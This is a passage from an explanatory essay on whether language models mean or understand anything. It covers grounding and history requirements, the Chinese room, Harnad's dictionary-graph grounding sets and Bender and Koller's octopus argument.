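# Grounding and history requirements as reasons to deny that language models understand

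## What is being denied, and what would make the denial principled

Language models, the neural networks behind most of today's chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of a text. Some philosophers and linguists deny that these models mean anything by the words they produce, or understand the words they receive. Some object that the model's words have no connection to the things they name. Others object that the model's internal states lack the right history of selection, by evolution or learning, which they think a state needs before it can be about anything. People disagree about whether these are good reasons or requirements drawn up to keep machines out, and about how much the answer matters.

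Mara shakes a coconut, hears nothing, and asks a chatbot whether the coconut is still good to eat. The chatbot correctly replies that it probably isn't, because a fresh coconut has water inside that sloshes, and silence suggests that the water has leaked away or dried up and the flesh may have spoiled. Mara thinks she has learned something about her coconut from a system that knows about coconuts. Her brother Tom thinks the reply meant nothing, because the chatbot has never come across a coconut and only puts words after other words.

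The two of them may not even be contradicting each other, since there are at least four claims they could be arguing about.

The weakest claim is that the reply is meaningful English. The word "coconut" refers to coconuts because of how English speakers use it, and this seems to hold whoever or whatever typed the word. Tom can grant that much. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a sceptical position that disputes even this claim, on which a model's output has no meaning of its own and readers project one onto it. But that dispute is mostly about where the meaning comes from, and on either view Mara can act on the reply and throw the coconut away.

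A stronger claim is that some internal state of the model is about coconuts. Philosophers call such a state a representation, and its content is what it is about. A representation has to be capable of being wrong. Smoke goes with fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke can't be wrong about fire. A state in the model that represents Mara's coconut as dry is wrong if the coconut turns out to be full.

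Understanding requires more than having internal states with content, because it requires a grasp of what words or situations mean. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models have internal states with content, but they add that this does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The human visual system, for example, has states about edges and shadows, but nobody supposes that the visual cortex understands what a shadow is. So Tom could be right that the chatbot understands nothing but wrong that nothing in it is about coconuts.

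Whether the model is conscious is a separate question from whether it understands, and the arguments about grounding and history can proceed without an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, one might hold that a program could understand without being conscious, or that a robot could have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language.

Asking a chatbot whether it understands does not settle these questions. The same encyclopedia entry reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words and explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". Minutes later, when asked about a well-known philosophical argument, it agreed that it lacks genuine comprehension. People have often written that computers understand and often written that they don't, and a system that learned from that writing can produce either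 claim.

### How a language model is made

Tom's remark about putting words after other words is a fair description of how the training starts. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached, its weight. A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

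P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "the coconut split open and out ran the", a decent model gives "water" a high probability, "milk" a lower one and "violin" almost none. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 3 for a probability of 0.05. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, without anyone writing a rule about coconuts.

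The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector is the same wherever the token occurs. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention then mixes in information from other tokens in proportion to their relevance. In an example from Millière and Buckner, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model link "it" to "class". When philosophers ask whether a model's internal states are about anything, they usually mean these updated vectors.

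This first stage, pretraining, produces what Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Such a model might well continue Mara's question with three more questions in the style of a cooking forum. To turn it into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it by training it on example prompts with suitable responses, and then adjusting it towards the kind of response that human judges ranked higher for being helpful, honest and harmless. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

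The fact that developers trained the model to predict tokens doesn't show that it cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that predicting tokens is all the model does because that is what it was trained to do. This inference overlooks fine-tuning, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it doesn't follow that leaving descendants is all an owl does. None of this shows that Mara is right, but it means that Tom needs a further premise, that something about how these models are made rules out meaning or understanding whatever the network learns.

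### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, offered a premise of that kind that covers every computer program. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, which he doesn't know, and a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols with one another purely by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are questions and his replies are answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

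It makes little difference to Searle's argument that Schank's program relied on hand-written scripts and a language model doesn't. Searle meant the argument to cover any computer simulation of the mind, and a person with enough time and paper could do a language model's arithmetic by hand.

The best-known objection is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics think this misses the point, because the man's activity could give rise to something else that understands Chinese even if he doesn't.

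Another exchange matters more for the later debate. Suppose the computer sits inside a robot with a camera for eyes and arms that move. Searle says this adds no understanding, because the man in the room just gets extra symbols without knowing that they come from a camera. Searle disagrees here with many of the people who now deny that language models mean anything, since they think a connection to the world is what the models lack. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a little man shuffling symbols may be the wrong sort of link between a robot and its surroundings, but that this doesn't rule out every other link.

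Searle asks what he has when he reads English that he lacks when he handles Chinese. He answers that he is an organism with a certain biological structure, and that this structure has the causal power to produce understanding. He doesn't insist on human biochemistry. Martians with brains made of different stuff might understand too, and he compares the matter to whether photosynthesis could happen with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. The comparison doesn't help him much, because biologists can say what photosynthesis produces and check a strange plant for it, whereas Searle names nothing that anyone could check a Martian for. Howard Gardner, who thought Searle was right about the room, still complained that he hadn't said precisely enough what the brain supplies. In later work Searle tied it to consciousness, a step that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support.

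### What makes a criterion ad hoc

A criterion for meaning or understanding is ad hoc if its only support is that it excludes the case its author wants excluded. It is natural to suspect this of a criterion when a critic says that machines are missing something but cannot say what.

The charge that a hypothesis is ad hoc comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and he objected to hypotheses that people add to a theory to save it from an awkward result. As Schindler reconstructs it in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Popper's complaint was that nobody can test such a hypothesis except on the result it was added to handle. Imre Lakatos's methodology was "a radical revision" of Popper's line between science and non-science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). Lakatos distinguished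 three faults in an added hypothesis: it may predict nothing new, it may make new predictions that nobody has confirmed, or it may have no place in the plan that guides the research programme.

Testability is a poor guide to whether a claim is ad hoc, even in physics. In the nineteenth century Lorentz and FitzGerald proposed that objects shrink in their direction of travel, which would explain why experiments had failed to detect the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. Physicists, including Lorentz, found the proposal contrived, but it had a consequence that experimenters could test separately, and a later experiment refuted it. Testability is an even worse guide in philosophy, where few claims predict the result of any experiment, so nearly all of them would count as ad hoc.

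Smid makes that objection in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* and replaces testability with explanation. His example starts from the theory that all bread nourishes. At least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit then die after eating bread. One could repair the theory by adding "except the bread in that village in that month", or by adding that poisoned bread doesn't nourish, that ergot is a poison, and that this bread contained ergot. Both repairs correctly exclude the same loaves, but only the first is ad hoc, because it doesn't explain the deaths.

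"All fluent speakers mean something by their words, except machines" closely resembles "all bread nourishes, except the bread from this village." It could be true, but the sceptic still has to identify a difference in machines that explains the exception, as ergot in the flour would explain the village's bread.

A criterion can be principled even if the sceptic was thinking about machines when proposing it. Astronomers proposed the planet Neptune to reconcile Newton's mechanics with the odd orbit of Uranus, and there is no evidence that their colleagues thought this ad hoc. Schindler argues that they had no cause to, because Newton's theory itself gave them good reason to expect a planet there. He also disputes the view, which he finds in the historian Gerald Holton, that calling something ad hoc only expresses a scientist's taste. If it did, nobody would have grounds to object when someone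 patched up a failing theory at will.

For a proposed criterion of meaning or understanding, all this suggests four tests:

1. Does anything support the criterion apart from its verdict on machines?
2. Does it give acceptable verdicts on humans and animals?
3. Is it clear what would satisfy it?
4. Does the difference it marks explain anything?

The test of independent support follows a rule that Smid quotes from Igor Douven, who was writing about a paradox of knowledge. Anyone who restricts a general principle needs a reason that bears on the concepts involved, besides the fact that the restriction removes the problem. For meaning, the obvious place to look for such a reason is in how people's words and thoughts come to be about things.

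Searle himself tests theories against familiar cases. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle replied that any theory with that result is false, since the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Sceptics' own criteria have to be tested the same way. If a criterion implies that hardly anyone means anything by "quark", that counts against it. How much it counts is debatable, because people sometimes give up intuitions about cases in favour of a good theory, as Ned Block pointed out in his reply to Searle.

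Searle's appeal to causal powers leaves it unclear what would satisfy the criterion. Wolfgang Stegemann's comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's essay, that no causal description exhausts understanding, has the same problem. It may be true, but it gives us nothing to look for in a machine or a person.

The demand for explanation responds to a worry that real understanding could turn out to make no difference. Suppose a system used language as well as people do in every context, and a thought experiment still convinced everyone that it didn't really understand. Real understanding would then be, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese room, "undetectable, causally inert, and irrelevant". But a difference can matter without showing up in every conversation. It might explain why a certain output counts as a mistake, or why a system that does well on familiar problems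 fails on unfamiliar ones.

Strictly speaking, whether a criterion is ad hoc depends only on independent support and explanation. A criterion that gives bad verdicts is more likely to be false than ad hoc, and a criterion is unfinished if nobody could tell how to satisfy it.

A criterion that only things made of carbon can understand would fail all four. Nothing in the study of language or thought points to carbon, and the idea appeals because computer chips are mostly silicon. The criterion allows that humans and animals can understand, but since they all contain carbon, it can't separate cases of understanding from cases without it. The man in Searle's room is made of carbon both when he reads English and when he shuffles Chinese symbols. And if surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that did the same job, the criterion implies that she would stop understanding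 at some point, even though her conversation went on as before. It is also less clear than it seems what would satisfy the criterion. If an engineer rebuilt Mara's chatbot on chips made of carbon nanotubes, a defender of the criterion would be unlikely to accept that it understood, and would start to specify which kind of carbon counts. The difference in material explains nothing either, since the rebuilt chatbot would give the same answers and make the same mistakes. Searle's critics have accused him of "substance chauvinism", a prejudice in favour of brain tissue, but the carbon criterion is cruder than his view, and his Martian example is meant to rule it out.

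### Grounding and history

Most serious proposals belong to one of two families. A grounding criterion requires a system's words or internal states to be connected to the world in some specified way before they count as meaningful. Stevan Harnad illustrates this with someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary, where every word leads only to other words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that listens in on an underwater telegraph cable but has never seen the things the messages are about. The required connection could be perception, bodily action, or a chain of causes that runs through other speakers, and these are very different demands. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, as the most basic. The claim that a model "isn't grounded" is therefore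 incomplete unless it specifies which connection is missing.

Under a history requirement, a state is about coconuts only if evolution or learning selected it for carrying information about coconuts; present wiring and behaviour aren't enough. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content in this way, through the functions that states acquired by selection. Its standard cases are a frog that snaps at flies and a man whom a bolt of lightning happens to assemble. On these theories, two systems could be identical in every part today and still differ in whether their states are about anything. History and grounding requirements can also be combined. Coelho Mollo and Millière require an informational link to the world and a suitable history of selection, and they argue that some language models have both.

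## The Chinese dictionary: words defined only by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese with only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She looks up a word and finds characters she can't read. She looks those up and finds more characters. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round, because she could keep looking up words forever without finding out what any of them means.

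Harnad thinks learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, but they could draw on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language. A computer program that only manipulates symbols is more like this second learner.

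Like the man in Searle's room, such a program handles symbols only by their shapes, which are arbitrary. The symbols are about horses or restaurants only because people interpret them that way, as with the words in a printed book. Human thoughts don't seem to work that way, since Mara's thought is about her coconut without anyone having to interpret it. So Harnad concludes that thinking can't consist only of manipulating symbols. At least some of a mind's symbols must connect to the world through something other than more symbols, and the symbol grounding problem is to explain what that something is.

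Harnad's other example of the problem was Searle's Chinese room, but he was more hopeful than Searle that a machine could solve it. Replies like Fodor's say that a program only needs the right sort of link to the world. Harnad thought this left nearly all of the problem unsolved, because the hard part is picking out which things a symbol refers to.

Harnad's own proposal starts with two kinds of internal state that aren't symbols. An iconic representation is a copy of the pattern that an object casts on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. By comparing these copies, an animal can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. But it can't recognise a horse as a horse from the copies alone, because horses cast endlessly many shapes, which blend into those of mules and donkeys. To recognise one, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that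 reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Evolution may supply some of the detectors for these features, but he thinks we learn most of them from experience.

Harnad thinks that neither kind of state means anything yet, any more than the image in a camera does. Meaning arises when category names are combined into descriptions. Suppose a child can recognise horses and stripes and has a name for each. If someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can identify a zebra the first time she sees one. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

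Harnad was criticizing symbolic programs like the one Searle attacked. He expected neural networks to help, since they could learn which features go with which names. Language models are neural networks, but they take in text, while Harnad's networks were supposed to take in patterns from the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's vectors are less arbitrary than the old symbols, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. They still think the old problem returns in a new form, with numbers defined only by other numbers.

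### How many words need another source of meaning

Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, including Harnad, give an exact version of the merry-go-round metaphor in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008). They treat a dictionary as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every word in a definition to the word being defined.

Here is a dictionary of seven words. Grammatical words such as "not", "from" and "something" don't count.

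| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| big | not small | small |
| small | not big | big |
| plant | something from a seed | seed |
| seed | something small from a plant | small, plant |
| tree | big plant | big, plant |
| forest | many trees | tree |
| coconut | big seed from a tree | big, seed, tree |

A reader can learn a word from this dictionary once she knows every word in its definition. If U is the set of words she knows and N(v) is the set of words in the definition of v, then one round of looking things up takes her from U to

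R(U) = U ∪ {v : N(v) ⊆ U}

She repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If she ends up with the whole dictionary, U is a grounding set.

Suppose she starts with "small" and "plant". In the first round she learns "big" and "seed". She can then use "big" and "plant" to learn "tree", followed by "forest" and "coconut". So two words are enough to learn the other five. One word is never enough in this dictionary, because "big" and "small" form one circle, "plant" and "seed" form another, and she needs to know a word from each.

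The words she starts with matter a lot. If she knows five of the seven words but not "plant" and "seed", she will never learn those two by looking them up.

Blondin Massé and colleagues prove that, in general, a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. If the reader knows no word in some circle, she can't learn any of them, because the first one she learned would have another word from the circle in its definition, and she would already need to know that word. Now suppose she knows a word from every circle but there are still words she can't learn from the definitions. Each of these must have another such word in its definition. Since the dictionary is finite, tracing these words back eventually leads to the same word twice. That makes a circle in which she knows no word, which contradicts the assumption.

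Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, looked for the smallest grounding sets of four real English dictionaries. They removed every word that no definition uses, then every word used only in the definitions of removed words, and so on until they could remove no more. They called the remaining words the Kernel. In the toy dictionary, this procedure removes "forest" and "coconut", then "tree", and leaves the two circles. Finding the smallest grounding set inside the Kernel is much harder, since no known method is fast for every graph. They computed the smallest sets for the two smaller dictionaries, and several days of computing found sets close to the smallest for the two larger ones.

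| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In all four dictionaries, about 1.3 to 1.5 per cent of the words are enough to reach the rest through definitions. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with a limited English vocabulary, and their editors meant to define everything using 2,000 common words, though they didn't quite keep to this. The computed sets are only about a fifth the size of that 2,000-word list.

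These numbers are rough. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the most common meaning of each word and ignored word order and grammar, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would count as the same definition. The method also assumes that people learn only in the direction of the arrows. But a reader who knows what coconuts are and reads that a coconut is a big seed from a tree has a fair chance of guessing what a seed is. That may matter for language models, which learn from how people use words, not just from definitions.

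The results also don't show that we learn the starting words through the senses. Blondin Massé and colleagues expected these words to be concrete and learned early. Words in the Kernel are more frequent than the rest, and people learn them younger. But most of the Kernel is a densely connected core, whose words are on average about as abstract as those outside the Kernel. Only the small clusters around the core are more concrete, and none of the differences is very large. The mathematics assumes that the reader already knows the starting words, however they were learned.

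### Harnad on ChatGPT

In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) treats ChatGPT as an enormous dictionary. The article is a dialogue with GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Harnad tells it early on that he will say it does not understand. GPT-4 agrees, and he has to keep asking it to find counterexamples instead.

He distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous, can learn by trial and error which ones to eat. This is direct grounding. If someone who already knows tells her which colours and shapes to look for, she can learn indirectly, with less risk of getting sick. But the description helps only if she already knows what the words for those colours and shapes refer to.

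When the chatbot tells Mara why a silent coconut is probably bad, she can connect the explanation to her experience of shaking bottles and hearing the water slosh. On Harnad's view the chatbot can't do this, because indirect grounding has to start from direct grounding, and it has no direct grounding to start from. A dictionary's words depend on its lexicographers for their meaning, and Harnad says ChatGPT's words are likewise "parasitic" on the people who wrote its training text.

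Harnad also argues that understanding a sentence feels like something and that ChatGPT feels nothing, so it does not understand. That is a claim about consciousness, and the dictionary argument does not support it.

He also admits he is surprised by how well ChatGPT does without grounding, and offers some hunches about why. One is that, over a huge number of sentences, the pattern of what people say and don't say may resemble what they are talking about, even though no single word does. If he is right, the dictionary comparison counts less against language models than it seems to, because a large body of text would contain much information about the world that definitions leave out.

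### Five kinds of grounding

The five kinds of grounding that Coelho Mollo and Millière count are not all connections to the world:

- Referential grounding connects Mara's thought with the coconut on her kitchen counter.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word or concept with the system's own sensory and motor representations, such as the look of a coconut or the movement of shaking one.
- Relational grounding connects a word with other words, as a dictionary connects "coconut" with "seed".
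- Communicative grounding connects one speaker's interpretation with another's. If Tom asks "the one in the fridge?" and Mara says "no, the one on the counter", they have made sure that they mean the same coconut.
- Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of information, such as a database that a chatbot searches before answering.

They argue that only referential grounding offers a way off the merry-go-round, because the other kinds connect representations with more representations. This is easy to accept when a word is connected with other words, but more surprising for sensorimotor grounding, which is how they read Harnad's own solution. If "coconut" is connected with a visual state, we still need to know what makes that state about coconuts. Someone might answer that the state resembles a coconut, but then the resemblance provides the connection to the world, and we would need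 to explain how.

To separate the two kinds of grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. Engineers fit millions of people with it and train a neural network on the recordings to predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next token. The network's word for coconuts would be richly connected with their look, sound and weight. But the network would have received only recordings of people's dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that however much sensorimotor grounding the network had, it would not follow that any of its states refer to coconuts.

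Harnad (2023) replied in *Vector Grounding?*, a blog post he wrote after skimming their paper, that they were discussing something other than what he had meant. For him, "apple" has direct grounding if the speaker can recognise apples in the world and do things with them. Someone with this capacity can take the apple from the bowl and leave the onion, so the word is connected to the apple itself, not just to a picture of one in the head. This fits his behavioural test from 1990, which was whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. The objection therefore doesn't seem to work against Harnad's theory, though it does work against a theory that connects words only with sensory states.

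But his view has a gap. Suppose Mara sometimes mistakes a brown wooden ball for a coconut. She can then pick out coconuts and certain wooden balls, and we can't tell from that capacity alone whether the balls are mistakes or are among the things her word "coconut" refers to. Harnad could answer that she learned the word through feedback, and that she would soon discover her mistake if she tried to crack the ball open. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on how she acquired the capacity. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to a history of selection or learning for much the same reason, to explain how a representation can be wrong.

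### Whether language models solve the problem or get round it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the charge of parasitism a formal setting. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, she consults texts and interprets them. On the model's route, she writes a prompt, the model computes an output, and she interprets that. Let h be her situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. The model's answer is sound if

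P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every claim she gets from the model is one that a well-informed person could have got from reliable texts. A hallucination is a claim that falls outside the human set. One of their examples is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy which the company's documents didn't contain.

Their diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs from people straight to the world and isn't part of the model's route. The people who wrote the training text had already connected their words to things, by seeing and handling those things and by having to justify what they said to other speakers. The model learns patterns in what they wrote. Floridi and colleagues say it learns that humans say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. So, in their view, language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than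 solve it.

The diagram can't prove this, because Floridi and colleagues left the arrow out on the grounds that the model has no experience of the world. They need to show that a connection running through human writers can't also be the model's own. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of a model's internal states track features of the world. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such tracking depends on grounding that people had already done. But they accept that someone who writes about Paris may be connected to the city by reading reliable historical documents. If so, a connection can pass through other people's words. To exclude the model, they need something like Harnad's further claim that a reader must have direct grounding for some words before other people's words can ground the rest.

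They are stricter than Harnad about what would count as direct. They think current cameras and robot bodies wouldn't be enough, because the system would still be processing digital representations of what its sensors pick up. Harnad thinks a language model that was also a robot, and could learn to recognise and handle things for itself, "would have a shot at it". His position is easier to defend, because a human brain also works on signals from the eyes and skin, so processing signals can't be what rules the robot out.

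### Is the sensorimotor criterion principled?

Harnad's criterion is that a system's words mean something to it only if it can recognise and handle the things named by enough of them, and can work out what the rest mean from descriptions.

The grounding criterion has support that doesn't depend on its verdict about machines. The woman with the Chinese dictionary is human, and she is stuck for a reason that would apply to anyone. But the dictionary argument supports a weaker claim than the criterion. It shows that a learner who has only definitions needs some other way to learn what words mean, but not that this must involve perception and physical action. Harnad has reasons for thinking it must, mainly from how people and animals learn categories, but someone could accept the dictionary argument and still look for an alternative.

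The grounding criterion mostly gives the right results for humans and animals. Animals and small children learn to sort things into kinds before they have names for them, or without ever having names. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, learned enough through her other senses to learn the rest through words, and Harnad makes a similar point about blind people's knowledge of colour. A harder case is a woman who loses her sight, her sense of touch and the use of her limbs at sixty. She can no longer recognise an apple or pick one up, but it would be absurd to say that she no longer understands the word. The obvious repair is to say that her present understanding comes from a capacity she once had. That seems right, but it makes the criterion partly a requirement about history.

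It is much clearer what would satisfy Harnad than what would satisfy Searle. We could put a horse, a mule and a donkey in front of a system and see whether it can tell which is which. The dictionary studies suggest how many words might need this treatment. Harnad usually says about a thousand, although he thinks real learners ground many more. In 2023, however, he asked for much more than this, a robot that behaves indistinguishably from a person over a whole lifetime, and said it was unclear how many senses or what kind of body it would need. The stricter demand from Floridi and colleagues is less clear than Harnad's, because they rule out data from sensors without saying what a machine could use instead.

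The criterion explains why a definition can teach Mara something but would teach nothing to a person who knew none of the words in it. It also explains why a model that takes in only text can't pick the coconut out of a pile of fruit, though that is close to restating the criterion. It explains much less about how such a model talks. If a text-only model can discuss coconuts sensibly for an hour, then either grounding isn't what makes sensible discussion possible, or the model has more grounding than Harnad allows. Harnad takes the first view, and his hunches concern what else might make it possible.

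## The octopus on the telegraph cable

A and B both speak English, and each lives alone on a desert island. They send each other messages by telegraph, over a cable along the seabed. A very clever octopus finds the cable and listens in. He knows no English and has never seen either island, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict what B will say to almost anything A sends. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable, and starts answering A himself.

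Bender and Koller (2020) used this story in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) to argue that language models don't learn meaning. The octopus stands for a model trained only on text.

At first the octopus fools A. In the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, slides for a course Bender taught, A and B chat about a sunset that looks like a lava lamp. Such talk is mostly social, and a reply only has to fit what came before.

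Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he can't build and test the catapult. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, though Bender and Koller think the reply would then make sense only because of how she interpreted it.

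Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. She needs an answer that works with real sticks against a real bear, but the octopus has no idea what she is talking about. His reply would give him away, but the bear eats A before she can notice.

### Form, intent and conventional meaning

Bender and Koller call anything observable about language its form: marks on a page, bytes, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as

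M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M pairs each expression with the intents it can convey. For example, "It's cold in here" can convey the intent to complain about the room or to get someone to shut the window. Understanding an utterance means recovering the intent behind it.

The conventional meaning of an expression is what stays constant across all its uses. A listener starts from this meaning and uses what she knows about the situation to guess what the speaker intends. If a photographer asks her to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning identifies only the emperor, and she has to infer that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

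Bender and Koller's definitions allow for intents about bank accounts, computer files and worlds that exist only in the speaker's mind, so not every word has to name an object. But the definitions do require conventional meanings to have interpretations, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true.

Their second example concerns the programming language Java, where intent and context matter much less. The meaning of a Java program is a function from inputs to outputs. Suppose we train a language model only on the text of all the Java code on GitHub, then give it a program and ask for the output. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair, because nothing in the training data shows what a computer does when it gets the code. They think it would be just as unfair to train a model on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then show it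 a picture and ask how many of the dogs are jumping.

### A prediction and a principle

The argument contains two claims. The first is a prediction that the octopus will eventually fail, because some new situation will require knowledge of the world that he doesn't have. The second is the principle that training on form alone cannot yield meaning, which, if true, holds however well the octopus replies.

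In 2020, the prediction seemed correct. Bender and Koller gave A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" When they tried a longer prompt in which a survival expert was about to give advice, one answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to hold the sticks overhead until your heart stops. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Its five attempts included seven, six, ten and five, but not eight. They argued that no pure language model, meaning one trained only to predict text, could do the sum.

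Chatbots of 2025 and 2026 can give workable plans for a small catapult and sensible advice about bears, do addition, and usually work out what a short Java program will print. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because these chatbots were trained on more than form. Many were trained on images, and nearly all on people's ratings of their answers. But the prediction about arithmetic failed for pure language models too. GPT-3, released in 2020 without any training on human ratings, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few examples in the prompt. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) cites later work in which even small networks learned addition from text.

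Bender and Koller's mistake seems to be assuming that a learner without meaning could only memorise. They reasoned that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that a language model is far too small to store most of its training text, so to predict the text well it has to find regularities that also apply to sentences it hasn't seen.

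The bear example is not a very good test of understanding, because many people who understand English well would have nothing useful to say about fighting a bear with sticks.

Without the prediction, the principle needs some other support. Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of difficulty with translation. Researchers had built systems that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would either seem to contradict their conclusion or mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If someone always takes the second option, no performance can count against the principle. The principle could still be true, but then the reasons for it can't come from how well or badly models perform.

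One possible reason is the definition of meaning, which relates form to something outside language, while the training data contain only form. But people often learn about one thing from data that consist entirely of another. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who saw lights move across the sky and went through several wrong theories before they found out why. The astronomers had somewhat of an advantage over the octopus, since they already knew about moving objects on the ground. Still, the comparison shows that the definition doesn't settle what someone could learn from form.

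Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. In one study they cite, babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from television or radio. In another, toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was looking at the same thing, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about young children, but they don't show that every kind of learner needs a live speaker or shared attention.

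The best reason is that form may leave open what the words are about, however much of it there is.

### Two gulls

Suppose two gulls live on A's island, one with a black beak and one with a yellow beak. A has named them Pip and Dot and tells B about them. Each gull chases the other, and both eat crabs. The octopus wants to know which gull is Pip.

| Message | If Pip is the black-beaked gull | If Pip is the yellow-beaked gull |
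|---|---|---|
| Pip chases Dot | true | true |
| Dot chases Pip | true | true |
| Pip eats crabs | true | true |
| Dot eats crabs | true | true |
| Pip has a black beak | true | false |

The first four messages fit both assignments equally well. If we swap the gulls, every sentence stays true and the names appear in the same patterns. A million more messages like these wouldn't show which assignment is right.

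The fifth message rules out the swapped interpretation for anyone who knows what "black" means. The octopus doesn't know, so he can swap "black" and "yellow" along with the gulls, which makes the message true again. If A writes that coal is black and bananas are yellow, he can swap coal and bananas too. Each new sentence makes the swapped interpretation more complicated but never impossible, as long as he is free to reinterpret other words.

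A little information from outside the messages would change this. Guerzhoy asks students what the octopus could conclude if he noticed that the messages were different when it was dark, or how he could use the tides to find the words for tides. Suppose he works out "night" this way, and A once wrote that the sky is black at night. He then has a good idea what "black" means, so he can work out from the fifth message which gull is Pip without having seen either gull.

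So Bender and Koller's principle has some independent support. The problem of the gulls would arise for any learner, human or machine, however well it talks. But the problem supports only a claim about reference, and only for cases where the text fits more than one assignment equally well. How common those cases are depends on how much the text rules out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

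### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that Bender and Koller assume without argument that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful words, such as "justice" and "wit", have no obvious object to refer to. We can think about an accordion the size of an aphid, although none exists. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the two names without knowing this, so the names can't have meant quite the same thing to them.

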